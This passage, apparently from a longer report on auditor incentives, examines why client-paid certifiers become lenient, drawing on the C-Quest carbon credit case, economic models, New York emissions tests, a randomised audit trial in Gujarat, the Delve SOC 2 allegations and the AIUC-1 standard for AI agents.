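In 2020 Verra adopted a cookstove methodology that Newcombe and colleagues had written. The indictment against Newcombe alleges that he favoured it because he believed it would give C-Quest more credits than existing methodologies would, according to REDD-Monitor's *Conflicts of interest and Verra’s cancellation* (2024). Verra's chief executive, Mandy Rambharos, told the Financial Times that Newcombe's place on the board was "not inappropriate". She said that board members must disclose conflicts and sometimes step aside from decisions.

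The methodology calculated credits from the number of stoves in use and the fuel each one saved. C-Quest surveyed a small number of homes and applied the results to the whole project. For example, if it visited 100 homes to represent 100,000 stoves and found 20 stoves broken, it should claim credits for 80,000 stoves. If staff repaired the 20 and recorded them as working all along, C-Quest could claim for all 100,000.

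The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) alleges in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) that C-Quest staff did this, and that they also altered survey data and sent false information to both the registry and the VVBs. Federal prosecutors describe surveys in Malawi and Zambia in August 2021 that showed only about half the expected savings in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). They allege that Newcombe called this "a disaster for us" and that Tridip Goswami, the head of carbon accounting, said the only option left was to "revise" the results.

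Prosecutors charged Newcombe and Goswami with fraud in October 2024. Both deny the charges, and Newcombe had earlier called the allegations part of an investor's plot to take over the company, according to Carbon Pulse's *Former CQC boss Newcombe denies wrongdoing allegations* (2024). Jason Steele, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty and is cooperating. Prosecutors did not charge C-Quest, which had reported the misconduct itself, but the company paid a $1 million civil penalty, according to Bracewell's *CFTC DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud* (2025).

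A judge delayed the trial in December 2024 while Newcombe had cancer treatment (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). The following August, the judge set the next hearing for 2026 (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health*, 2025). The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *United States v. Newcombe* lists the charges but no verdict.

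Several VVBs, including Carbon Check (India) and Earthood Services, had approved C-Quest's projects. Prosecutors have not accused either of a crime, and by November 2025 Verra had taken no public action against them. Verra says it is unfair to blame auditors for a developer's alleged fraud, and it has a point, since according to the CFTC, C-Quest lied to them too. Even so, a VVB that chose which homes to visit and arrived unannounced would probably have found broken stoves that nobody had repaired for the survey. Channel 4 News (2024) reported that 16 of the 30 families its journalists spoke to in one village were not using their stoves, usually because of damage. C-Quest strongly disputed the programme's findings.

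Verra suspended 26 of C-Quest's projects in June 2024. By October it had reviewed 22 and found exaggerated savings in all of them. At C-Quest's request, it cancelled 5,004,915 credits and reinstated the projects. Verra would have earned about $1 million for issuing the cancelled credits, at the 20 cents a credit that REDD-Monitor gives.

That total counts only the credits beyond what the methodology allowed. If the methodology was too generous, the remaining credits are still inflated. Barbara Haya, a carbon credit researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that cookstove projects worldwide had cut emissions by 44 million tonnes, not the 330 million they claimed. C-Quest signed an open letter criticising her methods. If she is right, honest auditors would still have approved most of the excess, because the rules allowed it. Verra has since released a new cookstove methodology,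 which the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market has approved. The council assesses methodologies and registries but does not accredit or monitor individual auditors.

### Who replaces a bad credit

When Verra finds that it has issued too many credits, it asks the developer's side to compensate for the excess. C-Quest did so, but the rice developers were much slower. Verra found that 25 of the 37 rice projects had together received about 4.56 million excess credits. By January 2025 the representatives of five projects had compensated for 480,000 of them, according to Verra's *Update on Compensation for VCU from Rejected Rice Cultivation Projects* (2025).

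Search CO2 was responsible for 2.22 million of the rest, and Verra suspended its account. Another 1.86 million belonged to Hefei Luyu's ten projects. Verra had little hold over Hefei Luyu, which had never had its own account because Shell represented it on the registry. Hefei Luyu and Shell ended their agreement on 11 September 2024, about two weeks after Verra rejected the projects. A legal expert argued in Climate Home News' *Shell dodges paying compensation for sham carbon credits in China* that Shell should still be responsible. Shell has said it did not manage or operate the projects. The projects had received partial compensation by December 2025, according to an article on the website Little Bunker (2025).

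Companies had already used more than 1.6 million of the rice credits. Shell, the largest user, retired over a million of them in January 2024, almost a year after Verra had stopped the projects. It used at least half of those to market liquefied natural gas as carbon neutral. Shell said it carefully screened the credits it bought.

Companies that use carbon credits later found to be excess mainly risk bad publicity, because Verra does not usually seek compensation from them. At Kariba, it asked for compensation for 15 million excess credits but left retired ones unchanged, so a company that had offset its emissions with them did not have to buy replacements.

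If buyers had to replace any credit that proved invalid, they would have more reason to investigate projects and to prefer those with strict auditors. Such a rule would also penalize buyers whom a developer had deceived, and a voluntary market that imposed it might lose customers.

Sales of voluntary credits fell from $1.9 billion in 2022 to $723 million in 2023, which Ostfeld attributes partly to reports of bad credits. Honest developers lost business along with dishonest ones, while many of the VVBs that had approved flawed projects kept working. A general loss of trust gives an individual auditor little reason to be strict, because most of the harm from its leniency falls on others.

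Lambert Schneider, a climate policy researcher at Germany's Oeko-Institut, suggests that registries hire the auditors and recover the cost through fees. The ratings firm Renoster proposed choosing auditors at random from a pool, paying them from a global fund and giving them bonuses for finding overclaimed credits. Verra replied in 2024 that random assignment would be complicated and could double the cost of an audit if the auditor came from another region, and that it would not adopt the proposals. It now scores auditors on the accuracy and consistency of their work, and can suspend those that do badly.

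Under Schneider's proposal, a developer could no longer drop an auditor for being strict. But Verra would choose the auditors, and it would still earn more when they approved more credits unless it also stopped charging per credit.

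## Does payment by the client make auditors lenient? A model and the experiments

The study of 95 carbon projects left open whether payment by the client makes auditors lenient. A simple model shows when to expect leniency, and economists have tested parts of the answer in studies of car emissions tests in New York and pollution audits of factories in India.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a certifier earns a profit *f* in each period from its ordinary business. It can then gain *b* by passing a client that should fail. This gain could be a bribe, but when clients pay for certification it is more often the fees the certifier would lose if the client went elsewhere. With probability *q* someone exposes the false certificate, and the certifier loses all its later business.

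The certifier values profit in the next period at only *d* times profit today, where *d* is less than 1. Its future business is therefore worth *df* + *d*²*f* + *d*³*f* and so on, which adds up to *df*/(1 − *d*). Cheating puts that sum at risk with probability *q*, so the certifier stays honest as long as

*b* ≤ *q* × *d* × *f* / (1 − *d*).

Take *d* = 0.9, which makes future business worth nine times one period's profit, and a bad client who is worth 20 to the certifier:

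| Profit per period (*f*) | Chance of exposure (*q*) | Largest gain the certifier would refuse | Response to an offer of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 45 | Honest |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9 | Lenient |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9 | Lenient |

The same limit applies to a certifier that would take such an offer in every period. With a profit of 10, always being honest is worth 100, counting the current period. Always cheating is worth about 55 if the chance of exposure is 0.5, and about 158 if it is 0.1.

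Low profits are harder to fix than a low chance of exposure. The certifier that earns 10 becomes honest once the chance of exposure passes about 0.22, which more inspections might achieve. If price competition has cut its profit to 2, its future business is worth only 18, so it would take the 20 even if exposure were certain, unless it also faced a fine.

The model overstates the effect of reputation because it assumes that exposure ends the certifier's business. But Quality Assurance International's name was still on organic food after the Constant fraud. If exposure costs a certifier only a fifth of its future business, the limit of 45 in the table falls to 9. Large clients, such as ITT for ACICS, make the problem worse because *b* grows with the fees they pay.

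### Strausz on prices and competition

Strausz calculates the bribe and the future profits in his model of a whole market. At a certification fee of *p*, sellers whose goods are worth less than 2*p* go without a certificate, and uncertified goods sell for *p*. The seller of a worthless good would gain most from a false certificate, which would raise the good's price from *p* to the maximum of 1, so that seller would pay a bribe of up to 1 − *p*. If inspection costs nothing, an honest certifier earns *p*(1 − 2*p*) per period on average. Buyers always discover a false certificate after using the good, so the chance of exposure is 1.

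With *d* = 0.9, a fee of 0.1 is too low to keep the certifier honest, because the bribe can reach 0.9 while future business is worth only 0.72. A monopolist would charge 0.25. The largest bribe is then 0.75 and future business is worth 1.125, so the certifier stays honest. Bribes paid as consulting work are worth less to the certifier than cash, which makes honesty somewhat easier to sustain.

Strausz concludes that honest certification needs fees well above cost. Even the monopoly fee may be too low for an impatient certifier. A higher fee helps because it raises the price of uncertified goods, so a bad seller gains less from a false certificate. When inspection is free, however, raising the fee above the monopoly level makes little practical difference. The monopoly fee keeps a certifier honest if *d* is at least 0.857, and the best possible fee, about 0.29, lowers that threshold only to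 0.854.

Competition matters much more. A certifier that serves the whole market risks losing every client's fees for one client's bribe at a time. If two certifiers split the market equally at a fee of 0.25, each has only about 0.56 to lose, which is less than the bribe of 0.75. Strausz shows that the lowest fee that can keep certifiers honest does so only if one certifier serves everyone, so price competition tends to end in monopoly. In the model, certifiers stop cutting fees before they all start cheating, because buyers stop believing any certifier that charges too little. Real markets lack that safeguard because few buyers know what a certifier charges.

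Strausz also argues from the model that a common remedy, separating auditing from consulting, may make capture more likely. Consulting contracts can work as bribes, but they are also part of the income that an honest auditor stands to lose by becoming dishonest. The US Congress separated the two services in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed with accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved.

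A certifier can also reduce the bribes sellers will pay by putting less detail on its certificates. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that this reduces the threat of capture, though it may also reduce the certifier's profits. One reason is that when certificates show only a pass, a worthless good with a false certificate sells for the average price of certified goods instead of the top price, so its seller will pay a smaller bribe.

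### Car emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions systems, and drivers choose which garage to use. The state fixes the fee, so garages cannot undercut one another. During the period studied, the fee was about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most garages also sell repairs, which bring in far more money than the tests.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in a garage's pass rate, after allowing for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood.

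Because 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, an increase of 0.09 percentage points means that slightly more than one in a hundred of the cars that would have failed now passed. That was at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. The first rival seemed to have about three times this average effect.

Pass rates might be higher in crowded areas for innocent reasons, such as better-kept cars. Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that only a contest for customers would explain:

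- Some garages test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a power company, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Mechanics can help a car to pass by clearing the fault codes from its computer. This is easier with cars from before the 2001 model year, because the rules let them take the test with more of their self-checks incomplete. Each rival raised the pass rate of these cars by about 0.25 points and that of newer cars by almost nothing.
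- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and the number of rivals made no clear difference to their results.
- Garages in their first year of testing responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones did.

The difference between older and newer cars is the hardest result to explain without leniency, because a neighbourhood's wealth or driving habits should not change abruptly at the 2001 model year. The comparison with fleet garages is weaker evidence. There were only 442 of them, and their pass rates fell where there were more garages nearby, which suggests that they differ from ordinary garages in other ways. Bennett and colleagues caution that their results do not definitively prove cause, since garages choose where to open.

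Other research on emissions tests supports the suspicion of cheating. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, and honest repairs seem unlikely to have worked so quickly.

In Strausz's model, competition threatens honesty by reducing each certifier's future profits. New York's garages could not cut their fees, so they competed on test results. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a low fixed price may push firms towards cheating by removing legitimate ways to compete. The state did try to catch offenders. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

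The finding on new garages somewhat supports the fears of the higher education groups about the October 2026 rule on new college accreditors. The comparison is loose, because drivers need a test every year and colleges renew accreditation far less often. Drivers also paid for tests at nearly all the garages, so the study cannot show what would happen if somebody else paid.

### The Gujarat trial

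Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there that could cause serious pollution must hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The board can cut off a factory's water or electricity, and in the year before the trial it did so to about one in ten of the factories in the study.

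The rules looked strict. Auditors needed qualified staff, had to renew their approval every two years, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. They could lose their approval for a false report. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, and auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

Factories paid about 23,000 rupees on average for an audit, according to *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), while an honest audit of a textile factory should have cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors must have been skipping some of the samples.

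The board asked researchers for help with reform in 2009, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which they belong. They took 473 factories in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and, by lot, moved 233 of them to a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
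- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year the fund also paid for accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges back-checked factories in both groups. Auditors had no warning that the colleges might check factories outside the new system.

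Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 per cent of factories as above the limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent, but readings for particles still clustered below the limit more often than the back-checks did. About three in ten factories in each group filed no report in a given year, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for this.

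Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the fund paid than when the factory did. Few studies of auditors separate capture from poor skill this clearly. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so incompetence cannot explain why they reported less of it when the factory paid.

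J-PAL reports that factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 28 per cent. They had a reason to once auditors reported honestly, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

### Which changes mattered

The trial changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and who checked the work. In the reputation model, random assignment and flat pay reduce *b*, because a lenient report no longer wins the next contract. Back-checks raise *q*, and a higher fee raises *f*. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the trial cannot show that payment by the client alone made auditors lenient.

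The researchers doubted that any one of the changes would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories would choose lenient ones. Random assignment alone would leave fees too low to pay for real samples. With back-checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency because it would bring in clients.

The accuracy bonus has the strongest separate evidence. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the other group. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so another change at the start of that year might explain the jump. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Near the end of the trial, auditors who had recently been back-checked at a factory under the old system became more accurate at such factories.

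The higher fee probably did little by itself. It roughly covered the extra cost of taking the samples, and audit firms that received it kept under-reporting at factories that paid them directly.

Verra objected to random assignment partly because of its cost. The Gujarat fund paid nearly twice the going rate, but the going rate had been too low to pay for a proper audit. A bigger obstacle is that researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, and they did so for only two years. A permanent scheme would need a levy or a public budget, and someone would have to run it honestly. A captured regulator could assign auditors at random and then ignore what they found.

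### Auditors who stay accurate

Not every auditor in Gujarat's old system misreported. Duflo and colleagues could measure the accuracy of 17 audit firms that factories had hired directly. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the back-checks found, but the gap was statistically significant for only seven. Accuracy ranged from no detectable bias to readings about 1.5 standard deviations too low.

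Surprisingly, accurate auditors found clients in this market at all, and they even seemed to earn more than less accurate ones. An auditor three-quarters of the way up the accuracy ranking earned about 12 per cent more per audit than one a quarter of the way up. Accurate auditors also seemed to earn more from consulting, which fits Strausz's point that such work can reward honesty. With only 17 firms, both differences could be due to chance.

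The evidence on penalties is firmer. The same step up the ranking was associated with 22 per cent fewer costly actions, such as closure orders, by the board against the auditor's clients. The board's head said that it knew which auditors were good. Duflo and colleagues suggest that cleaner factories hired accurate auditors to show the board that they were clean. But the benefit was about as large where researchers had assigned the auditor at random, so the board may have gone easier on factories with respected auditors, whether or not they were clean.

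Reputation kept some of the Gujarat auditors accurate because a regulator with its own inspectors read their reports and could tell accurate auditors from inaccurate ones, which shoppers cannot do. Even there, it kept only a minority of auditors accurate.

Training also seems to limit leniency. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Teams with more experience and more training in audit skills reported more violations. Teams reported fewer if a member had audited the supplier before, which supports rules that rotate auditors. Gujarat already had such a rule, but misreporting was still widespread there.

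Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. Training improved audits but did not remove the influence of payment. The study was not an experiment and used no back-checks, so reporting more violations may not mean an audit was more accurate. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ in other ways from those whose buyers pay.

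### Where nobody can measure again

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could sample the same chimney and compare the readings. A second team could check a carbon project's cookstoves in much the same way, but not its forecast of forest clearing. Random assignment and central payment will be easier to copy than the back-checks, including for those who propose pooled funding for AI audits.

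If nobody can prove a pass wrong, the chance of exposure stays low however many reviewers there are. Random assignment would still help by removing the reward for leniency, but bonuses for accuracy would be much harder to design. Honest reviewers may disagree about teaching quality or a forest's future, especially if they apply different standards, as ACICS argued in the case of Virginia International University. An auditor whose bonus depended on matching a second opinion would have a reason to guess what the other reviewer would think.

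## Company certificates for security and AI management: SOC 2, ISO 42001 and the Delve case

A second auditor can recheck a company's security records, unlike a forecast of forest clearing. Many AI companies hold certificates based on such records. These certificates cover how a company protects data or manages its AI, which is only loosely connected to how its models behave.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

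A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls. These are the measures that protect the data it holds, such as limiting who can log in. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules, and only a licensed accounting firm can give the opinion. The law does not require a report, but many large businesses will not buy software from a supplier without one.

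The company and the auditor each write part of the report. The company describes its systems, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor decides how to test each control, records the results and gives an overall opinion, which can be unfavourable. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

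Every SOC 2 report covers security. The client can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so a buyer who knows only that a supplier "has a SOC 2" doesn't know which of these four the auditor examined. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee". A SOC 2 report also isn't a test of an AI product, so a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice could still get a clean report if it protects the chatbot's data well.

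### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 deals with AI directly, but its certificate covers a company's system for managing AI, not the safety of any model. The company needs policies, people responsible for them, assessments of how its AI systems might affect others, and a way of correcting mistakes. The certifier checks whether these exist and whether staff follow them, but does not test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A company can therefore follow its procedures and still release a model with serious faults. The certificate applies only to the scope written on it, which may be a single product or office.

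ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for these certifiers by adding AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know about the technology, to ISO's general rules for certifiers of management systems. National accreditors such as UKAS apply the standard when they assess certifiers. Under it, companies still pay the certifiers that audit them.

As with other ISO standards, an unaccredited certifier can generally sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates lawfully, but it would risk a fraud case if it claimed accreditation it lacked or charged for an audit it never carried out. Accredited and unaccredited certificates both carry the standard's number, so a buyer has to find out who accredited the certifier and confirm it with that accreditor. SOC 2 auditing is harder to enter because the auditor needs an accountancy licence. The Delve case raises the question of how much protection the licence gives.

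### The Delve allegations

Delve sells software that helps companies get SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security. Two former MIT students, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded it in 2023. It was backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and later raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. Delve promised that the process would take days instead of months. Clients could use their own auditor or one from Delve's network.

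In late December 2025 an anonymous email told hundreds of clients that Delve had left a spreadsheet of their confidential audit reports publicly accessible. Several clients compared notes and published their findings in March 2026. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the auditors merely signed them.

The 575 leaked files consisted of 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms. The group searched the reports for oddly worded sentences and found the same nonsensical description of a company's computer systems in 493 of them. This shows that the 493 reports came from a common template, which may be harmless, though press accounts often go further and describe them as nearly identical. A few of the files also appear to be Delve's own trial runs, with "g" or "sdf" in place of the client's name, so the number of real clients is probably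 somewhat below 494.

The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports gave the same results in the same words, down to a missing verb. According to the reports, the auditor could not test certain controls because none of the 259 companies had suffered a security incident, lost a customer or changed its key staff during the period, typically three months. If each company independently had only a 2 per cent chance of losing a customer in that time, the chance that none of them did would be about half of one per cent.

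Some clients' draft reports contained test results and a favourable auditor's opinion before the clients had filled in the descriptions of their systems. A trial run for a company called "g" also had an auditor's report, which suggests that Delve's software could produce an auditor's opinion without any company to audit. The case resembles that of George Reuter in Missouri, who accredited a college that investigators had invented, except that nobody is known to have signed the report on "g".

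Drafts can change before an auditor signs them, so the case depends heavily on the final versions. DeepDelver compared drafts with the final reports that some clients, including Ziina and Cluely, had published, and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature. Those comparisons cover only a small part of the leak.

The group also examined the auditors and estimated that in the previous six months more than 99 per cent of Delve's clients had gone through one of two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient Certification for ISO 27001. It alleges that both operate from India through American mailbox addresses, although Delve described its auditors as based in the United States. An Indian auditor can do honest work, so the location matters mainly because Delve may have misled its clients about it. The drafts already carried Accorp's licence number. One report with another firm's name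 on the cover had Accorp's number at the end of the opinion, as if someone had replaced only the cover.

The prices add to the suspicion. Delve first quoted the client who wrote the account $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. After the client mentioned a competitor, Delve lowered the price to $6,000 and included an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the experts, they would have earned $30 an hour. The client says that the test never took place and that Delve told it an automated scan was enough. When the group approached Gradient directly, a director offered both audits for less than $2,000. Factories in Gujarat also paid far less than an honest audit would have cost.

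Clients were sometimes at fault too. The same client accepted ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. It also adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. When Delve's software gave false answers to a prospective customer's security questions, the client said nothing. It says it spoke out after the leak, though it had already lost several sales through its attempts to prove its security to stricter customers.

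### Delve's reply

Delve denies faking anything. According to its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve issues no reports, and licensed auditors test the controls independently before giving their opinions. Delve describes the ready-made minutes and policies as starting points for clients to edit. It says reports can be expected to look similar when companies adopt the same standard controls, and that auditors supplied the templates.

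The point about standard controls is reasonable, since two small software firms guard against many of the same threats and an auditor may test both in the same way. But the results should depend on what happened at each firm. By Delve's own account, the client edits a draft report before the auditors test the controls, so the draft should contain no test results. Delve does not explain why the leaked drafts did. An earlier Delve article, quoted by DeepDelver, had claimed that "no two audit reports are the same".

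The company's tone soon changed. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. He announced that it was removing some auditors from its network, stopping any automation involved in audits, and offering every active customer a free new audit and penetration test. He also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied its internal data and used it for a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context.

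The source may well have had a grudge or a commercial motive. But Kaushik's complaint that the attacker took Delve's audit-tracking spreadsheet implies that the spreadsheet is genuine. The new audits could help check the original ones if someone published how many clients passed. The check would be imperfect, since Delve itself offered the new audits and clients may have fixed their faults in the meantime.

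According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that clients including the AI coding company Lovable said they were moving to rival platforms. Delve is also a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI. According to Corrmag, Delve had certified another defendant, Berrie AI. The complaint cites the whistleblower's account, but its claims are only allegations. In May, Chio (2026) cautioned in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the claims against Delve remained unproven.

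If the allegations are true, the auditors did as little work as an accreditation mill while holding genuine licences. A buyer who looked up the licence number would have found nothing wrong. For the ISO certificates, accreditation itself is disputed. Delve calls the firms in its network accredited, while Inc. summarises the allegations as saying that the overseas firms were unaccredited. The leaked files don't include any ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so they are not direct evidence about AI management audits. But the client also pays for those audits, and software companies can prepare the paperwork for them in the same way.

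### Why buyers did not notice

Delve's clients mostly needed a report to win business from larger companies. Some also handled medical records or the personal data of Europeans, and a false report would not have excused them from the privacy laws that protect such data. IANS warned that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be legally liable.

The large companies that asked for the reports were at risk from poor security, so they had a reason to read them closely, but many apparently did not. The client who wrote the account found that quite a few prospective customers ticked a box and moved on. Chio, who runs a company that sells software for assessing suppliers, argues that buyers had learned to ask whether a supplier had a SOC 2 report when they should have asked whether the supplier did what the report described. An employee who approves a supplier with a clean report can also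 point to it to defend the decision if something goes wrong.

Even a careful reader would have struggled to tell from a single report whether it came from a template. Companies share SOC 2 reports in confidence with customers who ask for them, so each buyer usually sees only one report from any given supplier. Hundreds of buyers could each have read one of Delve's reports without seeing the similarities between them that suggested a template.

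Stricter buyers did better by asking for evidence behind the report. Some asked for the penetration test results or the latest risk assessment, which the client could not honestly supply. Such a request takes little effort. IANS recommends similar checks, and also asking how many clients the auditor handles in a year and whether it has a business relationship with the platform that prepared the evidence.

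Relying on a software platform for clients can make leniency more profitable for an auditor. In the reputation model, an auditor weighs the fees from one bad client against the rest of its business. If a platform sends it hundreds of clients, failing one may cost it the others as well. *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, by the accounting firm Boulay, argues that software platforms should not decide who audits their customers. Boulay has an interest in this position because it sells audits and does not rely on platforms for clients. Still, a platform that promises speed has little reason to keep recommending a slow auditor.

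### The accountants' peer review

SOC 2 auditors are subject to peer review, a programme run by the AICPA in which one accounting firm examines another's work, but they have no accreditor of the kind that supervises ISO certifiers. The firm under review chooses its reviewer, and an AICPA (2025) guide has a section on how to choose one. If the firm produces SOC 2 reports, the review must cover some of that work, according to the AICPA.

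A reviewer could meet this requirement by looking at one SOC 2 file, but one file, like a buyer's single copy, would not reveal a template. The AICPA now accepts that one file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the AICPA told reviewers in May to ask how firms use outside platforms and whether they finish audits implausibly fast. It advises reviewers who see signs of trouble to compare several reports, often about five. If the risk assessments, samples and tests are identical because the auditor did not adapt them to each client, the reviewer should class the work as "nonconforming", which means it does not meet professional standards.

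This check is well suited to what DeepDelver alleges. If 493 of 494 reports share the same text, almost any five will reveal it. But triggering the check still depends on a reviewer chosen by the firm under review. To reduce that weakness, the AICPA planned to start contacting reviewers of SOC 2 firms early in the process from June 2026, and it also has experts re-examine some reviewers' conclusions. Possible consequences include requiring a firm to change its quality system or have its finished work reviewed by outsiders. These are mild compared with losing a licence, which is decided by the authorities that license accountants.

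The AICPA's guidance responds to a general problem and makes no finding about Delve or its auditors. The institute's journal had published a warning about "fast and easy" reports in February, before the allegations appeared. Carl Mayes, the institute's vice president for ethics and firm quality, said some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms".

The market probably has few enough firms for the AICPA to check them all. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) found 261 confirmed SOC 2 auditors among 24,041 peer review records, roughly one per cent. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which sells software similar to Delve's, and the search may have missed some auditors. Even so, checking five reports from each of the 261 would mean reviewing only 1,305 reports. Blake Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* calls on the AICPA to police the use of its logo, so that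 buyers don't come to see the reports as a commodity or a fraud.

### AIUC-1 and the insurer behind it

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 do not cover how an AI product behaves when someone tries to misuse it. A newer standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created it with partners including the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

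AIUC-1 has more than 50 safeguards in six areas, including security, safety and reliability. Testers run thousands of scenarios, many based on real incidents, to try to make the agent misbehave. A company that passes gets a one-year certificate, and testing continues at least quarterly, according to Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company that holds the certificate. Organic certifiers, by comparison, inspect farms once a year. Frequent testing suits AI agents because developers can change them overnight.

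A second tester could repeat the scenarios, much as the engineering colleges retested Gujarat's chimneys. The results would vary more, because an agent can respond differently to the same request. If an agent fails one scenario in a thousand, a tester who runs 2,000 has roughly a one in seven chance of seeing no failures, and about the same chance of seeing four or more. Two honest testers could therefore disagree about the same agent. A back-check would be more useful if it covered many agents, because a lenient tester would find too few failures on average.

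AIUC also sells insurance. In an announcement by the audit firm Schellman, it describes its business as "certification, auditing, and insurance for AI agents". If an insured agent causes losses, the customer can claim on the policy. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, co-founder Rajiv Dattani discusses insurance as a way to align incentives. The episode's outline traces the idea to Benjamin Franklin, who helped found a Philadelphia fire insurer in 1752 that inspected houses before insuring them.

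Insurance could change a certifier's incentives in a way most remedies for captured certifiers do not, because an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage. Suppose a policy covers $5 million, and passing a weak agent raises the yearly chance of a full claim from 1 to 3 per cent. The expected cost rises by $100,000 a year, so an insurer that bears the whole risk should refuse to certify the agent unless the client brings in more than that.

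The argument depends on who bears the risk. If the certifier passes 90 per cent of the risk to other insurers, leniency costs it only $10,000 a year, and its fees might easily cover that. The podcast's outline mentions Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks. Those insurers would have their own reason to demand strict tests, but they would rely on the certifier's judgment much as other buyers do. An insurer also has no stake in a certified company that does not buy its policy, or in harm to people who cannot claim.

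Insurers also need to know which faults lead to losses. Fire insurers could learn this from houses that burned down, but few AI agents have been in use long enough to produce a comparable record. The podcast's outline refers to "synthetic loss data", or invented examples of losses. An insurer that misjudges the risk can be lenient without knowing it until claims arrive.

Critics of AIUC can point out that it wrote the standard with its partners, accredits the auditors who apply it, and also offers insurance. ISO, by contrast, writes standards but accredits nobody. There is some separation at AIUC because other firms do the audits. Schellman, a large American accounting firm, was the first that AIUC accredited, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. Both firms also sell other certificates or audits, so one client may bring an auditor several contracts. AIUC can withdraw an auditor's accreditation,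 but it would lose certification business if it did so often, and no outside accreditor has a similar power over AIUC.

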